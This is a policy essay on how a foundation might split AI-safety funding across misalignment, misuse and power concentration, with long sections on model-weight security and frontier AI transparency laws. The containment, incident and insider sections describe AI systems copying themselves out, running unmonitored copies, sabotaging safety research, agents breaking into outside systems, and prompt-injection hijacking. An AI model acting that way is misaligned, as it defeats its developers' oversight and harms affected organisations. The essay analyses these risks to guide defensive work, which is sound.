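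Compared with cross-cutting work, splitting the budget looks better if work on one risk also reduces others, as the 15 futures showed, and worse if it increases them. For instance, if would-be autocrats hesitate to use AI systems they can't trust, alignment research might score −1 against power concentration. The split would then score only 3 there, and the cross-cutting project would need a lower score to beat it.

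The dangers can also combine. Mengesha points out that AI companies' safety policies treat each kind of hazard separately and have no clear response to, say, a cyberattack that disables biosafety procedures in a research laboratory. Specialists in cybersecurity or biosecurity might not plan for that either. Scoring a project on each risk separately might therefore understate the good done by one that covers both.

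Uncertainty about the scores doesn't change expected value if the estimates are right on average. An even chance of scoring 2 or 6 has the same expected value as a certain 4. But the estimate for whichever project looks best is probably too high, because a project can rank first because it was overestimated as well as because it is good.

It is harder still to be confident that a project beats the split on *every* danger. If it has an 80 per cent chance of doing so on each of three dangers, and those chances are independent, it has only a 51 per cent chance of doing so on all three. Specialised projects can disappoint too, and if DNA screening fails, the split does nothing against misuse. Funders should most heavily discount the scores that outsiders have checked least, which will often be those of the cross-cutting project.

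### A minimum for each danger and a shared fund

A foundation could also combine the two policies. Suppose it reserves $5 million for specialised work on each danger and puts the other $15 million into a shared fund, which may support anything. The table shows the score against each danger if the whole shared fund goes to the cross-cutting project.

| Policy | Project scores 4 | Project scores only 2 | Project scores 4, with Karnofsky's diminishing returns |
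|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the cross-cutting project | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Equal split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 7.2 |
| Minimums plus shared fund | 3.67 | 2.67 | 9.1 |

In the first two columns, the mixed policy is a compromise. It gives up a third of a point if the cross-cutting project is as good as it looks, but avoids some of the loss if the project disappoints. In the last column, it scores highest by a wide margin because it supports four projects and each gets the early money that does the most good. That result assumes that the benefits of the cross-cutting project and the specialists simply add up.

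The funder can also allocate the shared fund according to the evidence. If she gives misalignment a weight of 60 per cent, she can put the whole shared fund into alignment research. Without diminishing returns, the expected value is then 4.67 and the worst score is 1.67. Spending all $30 million on alignment research would give an expected value of 6 and a worst score of 0, so she gives up some expected value to make sure every danger gets some money. The separate minimums also keep an officer accountable for results on each danger.

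With constant returns, however, the mixed policy never comes first by any of the three rules. It protects against errors in the scores or probabilities. The staged plan with the $6 million trial does better still, scoring 4 if the project is good and 3.07 if it is poor, but only if the trial's result is correct and the delay does no harm. A trial might work for software that monitors a company's staff. The mixed policy makes more sense for a transparency law, because the law's effects could take years to appear and the specialists would meanwhile be waiting for money they need to hire people.

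A single cross-cutting grant should not count towards all three minimums, because the foundation could then meet them without funding any specialist. The shared fund can also undo part of what a minimum achieves. Spending its $15 million on the chip limits would lower the score against power concentration from 1.67 to 1.17, so the officer for that danger should be able to object.

A minimum can also lead the foundation to fund poor projects. If the best available work on power concentration scored 2 instead of 10, the reserved $5 million would add only a third of a point. The foundation should be able to save that money for a later year.

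The size of the minimums should depend on how much the funder trusts the cross-cutting scores. To guarantee 2 points against every danger from specialised work alone, she would have to reserve $6 million for each, which leaves $12 million for the shared fund. Reserving that much is probably too cautious if outsiders have tested the cross-cutting project and confirmed its scores, but she might want to reserve even more if the scores come from the applicant.

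## Information security

Information security seems a natural choice for the cross-cutting project in those tables. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, writing in a personal capacity, surveyed the field in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. Chaver suggests choosing a problem by the attacker one fears most (a rogue AI, a hostile state or terrorists), but expects much of the work to be "robustly useful against all three". But the list omits an executive who wants to seize power, and Chaver concedes that better security may increase concentration of power.

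### Three projects under one name

A grant for "security" could pay for any of three projects:

- *Theft protection* stops outsiders from copying model weights.
- *Insider controls* stop employees, including executives, from secretly altering a model or using it in ways the company's rules forbid.
- *Containment* keeps AI systems from acting outside the environment they have permission to work in.

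Suppose one company has all three problems in the same week. A foreign intelligence service bribes a technician to smuggle out a copy of the newest model. The chief executive tells two loyal engineers to train the next model to favour him. A model working overnight on the company's code connects to a server it has no permission to use. A guard who searches bags at the door might catch the technician, but he wouldn't notice the engineers, who carry nothing out, or the model.

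### RAND's attack routes and security levels

Developers and funders usually describe security in terms that RAND introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report covers only theft, not tampering. It concentrates on the weights because they contain the results of everything that went into training, and because a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. As the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

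RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Thieves could exploit flaws in software, steal an employee's password, break the access-control system, or find a forgotten copy with weaker protection. They could attack the AI system directly, for instance by asking a model enough questions to train an imitation of it. They could pick up signals that computers leak, walk into the building, tamper with equipment before the company buys it, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. Some of these methods are cheap. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

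The experts estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. RAND then defined a security level for each class and assigned protective measures to it. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption, logins that need more than a password |
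| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
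| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits at SL4 work because model weights are such large files. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the hardware lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send them all. The same limit would still allow more than a billion words of answers to customers each day.

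RAND mainly advises companies to keep copies of the weights in a few closely monitored places, reduce the number of people who can reach them, and hire skilled outsiders to try to steal them. It also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside a protected part of the chip. Companies need all of these measures, because a strong defence on one route of attack doesn't make up for a gap on another. Some measures take years, so RAND advises starting those early.

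The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to normal work. A company that claims SL4 is therefore claiming to have followed expert advice, which is a weaker claim than having withstood a real attack by an intelligence agency.

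### How secure developers are now

In a February 2024 talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the head of Palisade Research guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Palisade is a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, and he had previously worked on security at Anthropic. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading developers at roughly SL3 but gives no evidence for that rating, so the apparent progress may only reflect a difference in judgment. The essay credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, which lets only approved programs run. It also credits the company with limiting outgoing data, but Anthropic enforces those limits in its network, and SL4 requires enforcing them in hardware.

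The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. That is only slightly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

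Some recent security failures didn't require the capabilities of a spy agency. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. The month before, a misconfigured website system revealed the model's existence early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code.

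Not all developers aim for the top level either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, which recommends SL2 for some models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The policy recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but says the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

### What the highest level would take

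RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wants leading companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, one of the task force's leaders said it had about 40 people. By March 2026 it had about 100 in its technical group alone.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft. Companies would keep the most sensitive weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed code could run there. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and important operations on the weights would need two people's approval. A physical limit would restrict how much data could leave an enclave, and larger transfers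 would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

Recent public estimates of the total cost are hard to find. The billion dollars mentioned in the draft standard is a hypothetical attacker's budget, not the cost of meeting the standard. In his 2024 talk, the head of Palisade guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that this was not a well-calibrated estimate. Researchers would also work more slowly, since they couldn't install new programs or work from home whenever they liked. If only one company accepted those limits, it could fall behind its competitors.

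SL5 may be feasible sooner for facilities that only run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already build such facilities with proven technology. They would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government that wants to run one finished model, but a company that retrains its models every week would still need another way to protect them.

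### Whom better theft protection stops

Protecting AI models from theft helps prevent misuse. Palisade removed the safety training from Llama 2, an openly released model, for a few hundred dollars. Anyone who stole a more powerful model could probably do the same, and the developer could no longer monitor its use or block the thief's account.

However, the people most likely to benefit from a model may not be able to steal it. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that attackers with few or moderate resources would gain the most help with biological weapons, but are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of a criminal syndicate. The four people in the rented laboratory are an extreme case. Good SL2 or SL3 security would probably keep them out, and upgrading from SL3 to SL5 would mostly protect against states. The upgrade would reduce the risk from the four only indirectly,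 by preventing a state from stealing the model and then selling it or letting it leak.

The basic measures probably do the most against small groups, but companies already have good commercial reasons to pay for them, so they have less need of a funder's money. Companies lack incentives to reach SL5, but at that level the argument about misuse mainly concerns hostile governments.

Protecting models from theft can also reduce or increase power concentration. It keeps a foreign dictator from getting a powerful model for surveillance or war, but it also keeps everyone else except the owner from having one. *AI-enabled coups* lists both information security and shared access to AI capabilities among its remedies. The two are compatible, because a company can secure its weights and still let courts, legislators and competitors use the model through its servers. But a company can also secure its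 weights and give no one else access. A funder worried about power concentration should therefore fund work on shared access alongside theft protection, or make sure that someone else is doing that work.

### Whether security makes a race worse

Protecting model weights from theft could make developers, or the countries behind them, race harder. Suppose that exclusive use of the best AI is worth D to the winner, and that with probability p a rival steals the weights and wipes out the advantage. The winner's expected prize is then D(1 − p). If better security cuts p from 0.8 to 0.2, the expected prize quadruples from 0.2D to 0.8D.

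Better security makes winning worth more, which can change a company's decision about safety. Suppose skipping some tests would raise a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the company counts the extra risk of disaster as a loss of 0.05D. The shortcut is worth only 0.02D with weak security, so the company runs the tests, but it is worth 0.08D with strong security, so the company skips them. Its rival also has more reason to hurry, since it can no longer count on stealing what it fails to build. The rival might even attack the leader first, and Chaver mentions a pre-emptive strike as a possible side effect of better security.

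The opposite argument is about what happens once someone is ahead. Suppose a company leads by nine months and wants to spend six of them making its model safer. If a rival steals the model, the company loses its lead and will probably give up its plan to slow down. Its chance of keeping the lead is one in five if the probability of theft, p, is 0.8, and four in five if p is 0.2. The thief may also be reckless. In his talk, the head of Palisade argued that anyone under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow the safety plan its developer wrote for it.

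The term 1 − p matters in both arguments because security preserves a lead however the leader uses it. The effect on misalignment therefore depends largely on whether the leader would use the time for safety, which a security grant can't guarantee. If a government merged its AI companies, it would likewise be uncertain whether its lead over China would be used for safety.

A leading developer's advantage may be short even if nobody steals its model. In April 2026 LexBlog, a site for legal commentary, cited an estimate that others would match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 24 months. If rivals can build an equivalent model in a year without stealing anything, perfect security protects only a year's lead. A lead that short is less worth racing for, but it also leaves less time to slow down. Rivals can catch up even faster if they steal ideas, and securing model weights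 does little to prevent that.

Both arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, not on data. Theft protection still seems more likely to reduce the risk of misalignment than to increase it. A reckless thief would do harm when AI systems were already very capable. The larger prize only matters if developers consider theft when deciding how fast to go, and customers and investors, among others, already give them reasons to hurry. But a funder who is confident that governments already weigh theft this way could reasonably disagree.

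### When limiting misuse concentrates access

Even if a developer protects a model's weights perfectly, it still has to decide who may use the model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company started Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access, rather than releasing the model to the public, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the participants as a few major technology companies, while LexBlog puts them at about 40 organisations.

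OpenAI made a similar choice the same month. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, it announced GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra cyber capabilities and fewer restrictions, and offered it to vetted defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Three weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Cyber, which it had trained mainly to refuse fewer security requests.

Someone who mainly fears misuse has good reason to approve of the restriction. If a bank can find and fix a flaw before criminals have a tool that would find it, the restriction has prevented an attack.

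The effect on power concentration is less clear. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a forum post from May 2026, applies the arguments in Forethought's report on coups, published a year before Mythos, to the new model. It argues that a small group with such a model could disrupt important computer systems during a disputed election or another crisis. Fewer people would have to cooperate, and they would need less expertise. Project Glasswing reduces this danger by strengthening likely targets, but it also lets one private company decide which institutions may defend themselves with the best tools, without agreed criteria or democratic control. A government that depends on a foreign company for this protection loses some independence.

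A commenter on the post added that the longer one company has such a model to itself, the more reason outsiders have to pressure or infiltrate it. The commenter also asked how anyone would know if a participant found a valuable flaw and kept it secret or sold it. The restriction can also fail at its main purpose, since unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor on the day Project Glasswing began.

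Anthropic's decision not to release the model to everyone in April seems reasonable if defenders use the delay well, but the details determine whether the delay makes power concentration much worse. The same commenter mentioned Google's Project Zero, a security team that normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A restricted release could also have a deadline, which the company could extend only if it gave its reasons publicly. An outside panel could choose some of the participants and reserve places for hospitals, election authorities and volunteers who maintain widely used software. A foundation could pay for that panel, and for staff to help small organisations make the repairs. This would probably do more to limit power concentration than further improvements to information security.

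### Security against the people in charge

RAND's security levels mostly treat insiders as people who might steal model weights. At SL3, for example, a company has to stop a disgruntled employee from stealing them. But an executive could give a model a secret loyalty without stealing its weights.

The draft SL5 standard includes some of the right controls. Allowing only tested and signed code to run near the weights stops an engineer from quietly adding a program there, and requiring two people to approve an operation stops one person from doing it alone. But the chief executive may be able to choose both people. The company's own chief security officer or a site security manager decides whether a facility meets the standard, and either could be dismissed for saying no. RAND's SL4 goes a little further by giving the security team the power to resist pressure from other parts of the organisation,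 and by calling for checks on investors and others with influence.

The controls can only be effective against executives if someone outside the company takes part. For example, a change to a leading model's training might need a third approval, from an independent trustee whom the chief executive can't dismiss. For each training run, the trustee would also receive a record that nobody inside the company could alter. An auditor could then check whether the released model was the one that passed its tests.

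The same records would help against misalignment if an AI system tried to pass a hidden aim to its successor, for the same reasons that coups and AI takeovers overlap. They do less against misuse. Companies keep some models with no safety training for tests and research, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an inventory of these and stronger protection for the riskier ones. These measures could stop an employee from using one to plan an attack or giving it to someone who would, but they wouldn't affect people who misuse models that the company sells to the public.

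Insider controls can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Thiergart and colleagues think that private background checks may not stop capable spies, and that companies may need the government's help. But if officials decide who may work on the most powerful AI, they could exclude people likely to resist an illegal order. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government is willing to use state power against it. A trustee in the same country would face the same pressure.

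### Containing the AI system

Containment means treating the model itself as a possible attacker. The developer gives an AI agent only the permissions its task requires, runs experiments on isolated machines, and watches for attempts to get around these limits. In July 2026, for example, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the company Hugging Face, according to a report published that August by the research nonprofit METR.

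Protecting AI models from theft also gives some protection against misaligned AI. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows down both a spy stealing a model and a model trying to copy itself to an outside server. Thiergart and colleagues therefore expect their measures to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned AI, though their first draft contains none designed specifically for that purpose.

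The overlap does not include harm the model can do without leaving the developer's computers. It could sabotage safety research, or start an unmonitored copy of itself on those computers, which Chaver calls a rogue deployment. Neither requires data to leave the network, so a limit on outgoing data would not prevent them. The developer needs to know what every program on its machines is doing, including programs that AI systems wrote.

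Someone who mainly fears misalignment should value this work highly, especially if alignment research doesn't succeed in time. It can also limit misuse, because outsiders sometimes hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document, and a hijacked agent can do less damage if it has few permissions. It does little to prevent power concentration, and like alignment research, it might make would-be autocrats more willing to rely on AI.

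Chaver thinks it is reasonable to object that a truly superintelligent AI would evade any security. If that is right, containment can only be a temporary defence, while AI systems are dangerous but people can still outwit or overpower them. Developers might hand over much of their research to AI during that period, so even a temporary defence could be valuable.

### What a foundation can add

The foundation with $30 million would waste its money by paying for guards and chips. AI companies own what they are protecting, and governments have intelligence agencies, classified information and far more money than any foundation. If an AI company spent $30 billion a year and SL5 took a third of that, SL5 would cost $10 billion, more than 300 times the foundation's budget.

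Donors have had more influence through early research. They paid for RAND's 2024 report, which, according to Chaver, the industry then adopted as a voluntary standard and which now appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Donors also helped pay for RAND's design for secure data centres. A single company has little reason to fund such work, because its competitors would benefit equally.

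According to Chaver, think tanks propose solutions, but few organisations outside the AI companies turn them into something a company could install. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against the most extreme risks, amounting to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time jobs. Assuming each person costs $250,000 a year, a $10 million grant would pay for 40 more people for a year. But experienced security engineers who understand AI systems are scarce, and the grant might move some of them from one useful job to another.

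*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) can give funders some idea of cheaper projects. It reports how experts ranked work by importance and estimates the work's cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights were among the ten most important areas, but neither was among the ten most cost-effective. Those included a shared library of security tools, standards for testers who imitate skilled attackers, incident response plans, and studies of how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on.

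These rankings are only a rough guide. The importance scores came from a workshop of 14 people, and "cost" included effort and difficulty as well as money. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests to AI developers and could gain from some of the recommendations. They disclosed this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Even so, a foundation should get a second opinion before relying on this list to fund testing standards.

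The case for philanthropic funding is probably strongest for insider controls. Companies want protection from thieves, but chief executives have little reason to buy controls that they can't override, and governments have little reason to fund protection against themselves. Containment comes next. Chaver thinks that people outside the AI safety community are unlikely to work on it, though companies may become more interested now that their own agents have caused trouble. For theft protection, a foundation should fund only shared designs and standards that no company wants to pay for alone.

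### Five questions for three grants

The table applies the five questions to one possible grant of each kind.

| Question | Theft protection | Insider controls | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the money for? | A free, tested design for hardware that limits how fast data can leave a server | A trial in which an outside trustee approves changes to a model's training and receives the records | Tools that detect an unmonitored copy of a model on the developer's own machines |
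| What would each view say it does? | Misuse: stops states and organised criminals. Misalignment: probably helps. Power concentration: could go either way | Power concentration: helps a lot if the trustee is independent. Misalignment: helps if AI tampers with training. Misuse: helps only against staff | Misalignment: helps while people can still stop the system. Misuse: little, since customers don't run these copies. Power concentration: little, or slightly harmful |
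| How could it do harm? | It raises the prize for winning a race and protects exclusive access | The trustee becomes a target for pressure, or the records expose whistleblowers | The developer trusts weak tools and gives a dangerous model more freedom |
| Does it beat the equal split? | Probably not, because of power concentration | Probably not, because of misuse | Probably not, because of power concentration |
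| What finding would change the verdict? | Hired attackers get the weights out by another route, or a developer makes a binding promise to share access | An executive and two loyal engineers alter a model in a staged test and the trustee doesn't notice | A model instructed to start a hidden copy succeeds repeatedly |

None of the three grants seems likely to beat the equal split on every danger. Insider controls could still be an excellent specialised project for the split's power concentration share, and containment for its misalignment share. Theft protection is a weaker choice for the misuse share if the funder mainly worries about small groups with biological weapons, because masks, air filters or DNA screening would probably do more against them. It is a better choice if she worries more about hostile states.

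A single grant may be able to serve all three projects. A developer could send every request to copy, change or run a powerful model through one approval system, whether the request came from a technician, an executive or an AI agent. An outsider could hold one of the keys and a copy of the records. This system would address theft, secret loyalties and rogue deployments. The foundation could start with a $3 million trial at one company and compare it with splitting the same sum equally among the three projects. The trial would have to include a staged attempt to bypass the system by someone senior enough to dismiss the security team, though companies are less likely to volunteer for that test than for any other.

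## Transparency requirements

A developer that voluntarily lets an outsider keep a copy of its records can later stop doing so, whereas transparency requirements make disclosure mandatory. Supporters call these requirements cross-cutting because people worried about different risks can all use the same disclosures. Whether the disclosures are useful to all of them depends on which facts developers must reveal and who can see them.

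### What to disclose, and to whom

A developer could disclose what a model can do, how it plans to keep the model safe, what has gone wrong, how its own staff use the model, and what instructions it has given the model. It could tell the public, a regulator or an independent auditor. Rivals can also read anything it tells the public.

| Disclosure | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Who needs the details |
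|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Shows when a model might be able to evade control | Tells defenders what to prepare for, but may guide attackers | Shows how far ahead one developer is | Regulator and auditor |
| Safety plans | Lets experts look for gaps | Lets experts question the safeguards | Shows who can overrule the safety team | Public |
| Incidents | Reveals patterns across companies | Reveals new methods of attack | Little, unless abuses by insiders count | Regulator, rivals and victims |
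| Internal use | Shows where unreleased models work unsupervised | Little | Shows who has the strongest models and what for | Regulator, auditor and legislature |
| Instructions to models | Gives a standard for judging behaviour | Shows what a model should refuse | Makes a hidden loyalty harder to keep | Public, with an auditor to confirm them |

Incident reports probably matter most to someone who fears misalignment. Suppose a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself and hides the logs. Its developer's engineers fix the problem and blame one odd training run. If four other companies have seen the same thing, the cause may be a training method they share, but only someone who receives all five reports can notice the pattern. A regulator with those reports could warn every developer without telling the public how the models did it.

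For power concentration, a company's internal use of its models is more revealing. In Hadshar's story about Apex AI, outsiders didn't know how much better the company's own systems were than the ones it sold, or who was using them for what. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would miss this, because a company can gain power with a model it never releases. Regular reports could show that a few executives have had a much stronger model to themselves for nine months. But if the reports go only to officials who are working with those executives, nobody else will find out, so a legislature should get them as well.

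Published instructions let outsiders compare how a model behaves with how its developer told it to behave. But someone who gave a model a secret loyalty wouldn't publish it, so an auditor would have to check that the published instructions are the ones in use and search the model for aims that came from its training.

### Four sets of rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, a large developer must:

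- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers give most of the detail to the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks.

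| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
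| Outside checks | Developer describes its own use of them | Developer describes its own use of them | Yearly independent audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Misalignment | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Misuse | Partly named | Partly named | Partly named | Named |
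| Power concentration | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Only an example |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's bill was originally stronger, allowing penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). In late negotiations, lawmakers replaced much of it with text from California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The amended act takes effect in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

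Illinois then became the first state to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the text he signed, so the final law may differ. In the earlier version, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require them to stay on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

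The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own plan, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak plan could pass every year.

### The dangers the laws leave out

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

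The first is misuse and the second is misalignment. The third could be either, but it leaves a gap. If a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network and supervises every step, the attack falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

The definition doesn't cover a small group that uses AI to take power, unless its model also does one of those three things on that scale. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. In Hadshar's story, Apex gained its influence through a government project and broke no obvious law. Apex could have sent the state complete and honest quarterly summaries without mentioning any of this.

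State laws come closest to addressing the problem by requiring developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer has to tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of it. A company whose shares trade publicly has to list only owners of 50 per cent or more, so Anthropic might now have nobody to list. The higher threshold probably hides little, because securities rules already require large shareholders of public companies to identify themselves. But a list of owners doesn't show what executives do with an unreleased model.

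The European code covers more. The version in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The last would include some ways of using AI to gain power. The code also counts senior managers among possible insider threats, which the RAND security levels mostly don't. But "concentration of power" itself appears only in a long list of examples for developers to consider when looking for other risks.

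### What disclosure has achieved so far

Developers don't steadily become more open on their own. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on what they publish about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition used new questions and included new companies, so some of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. Companies revealed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. The state laws require little disclosure on these subjects, though the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

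*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) checked the public record of 16 companies for evidence that they had kept eight promises to the White House. The average company earned only a little over half of the available points, and 11 of the 16 earned none for protecting model weights. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so some of those companies may have had good security. The promises were also less detailed than the companies' own safety plans. The study still shows how little an outsider can confirm when developers choose what to publish.

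Incidents in 2026 exposed a weakness in the new laws. OpenAI gave late notice that one of its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The state laws might not have required OpenAI to report it at all. They define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or a catastrophe. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that gets into a government system without such harm or deception fits none of the four.

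The European code is better here, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. But under all four sets of rules, the reports go to authorities, and the developer doesn't have to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

A legal deadline may not be enough either. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the Australian National Audit Office, and has had a duty to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator. An audit found that it reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency may be unusually slow, but a company with a reputation to protect has at least as much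 reason to delay.

Required disclosures that clearly changed a developer's decision are harder to find. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities and its decision to restrict the model at the same time, so the announcement didn't cause the restriction. Knowing that it would have to publish its findings may have influenced the company, but outsiders can't tell. Official evidence will also arrive slowly. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents by January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

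### A critic who changed sides

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, which was narrower. SB 53 passed the state senate by 29 votes to 8 and the assembly by 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

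The bill changed so much that Ball may have come to support it without changing his mind about AI regulation. SB 53 lets a developer decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as it publishes its plan and follows it. Like the joint essay's endorsement of disclosure, his support suggests that people with very different expectations of AI can accept a transparency law. That doesn't mean the law helps against all three dangers, since someone may support a bill mainly because it imposes little burden.

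That should worry a funder, because a bill that gains supporters by losing its powers is popular partly because it does less. The cut in New York's penalties fits this pattern. Illinois is an encouraging exception. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists its bill, which includes audits, as broadly bipartisan.

### Objections to disclosure

Disclosure can help the wrong people. A detailed account of how a model helped with a virus would be useful to the four people in the rented laboratory, and an account of a training method would be useful to a rival. All three states let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but developers could misuse this to hide embarrassing facts as trade secrets. They have to explain the nature of each redaction, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Having an auditor read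 the full text, as in Illinois, seems the best way to check the redactions while keeping sensitive details private.

Compliance can also favour large companies. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.025 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. The states reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the expensive duties. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. The burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company just above the $500 million line.

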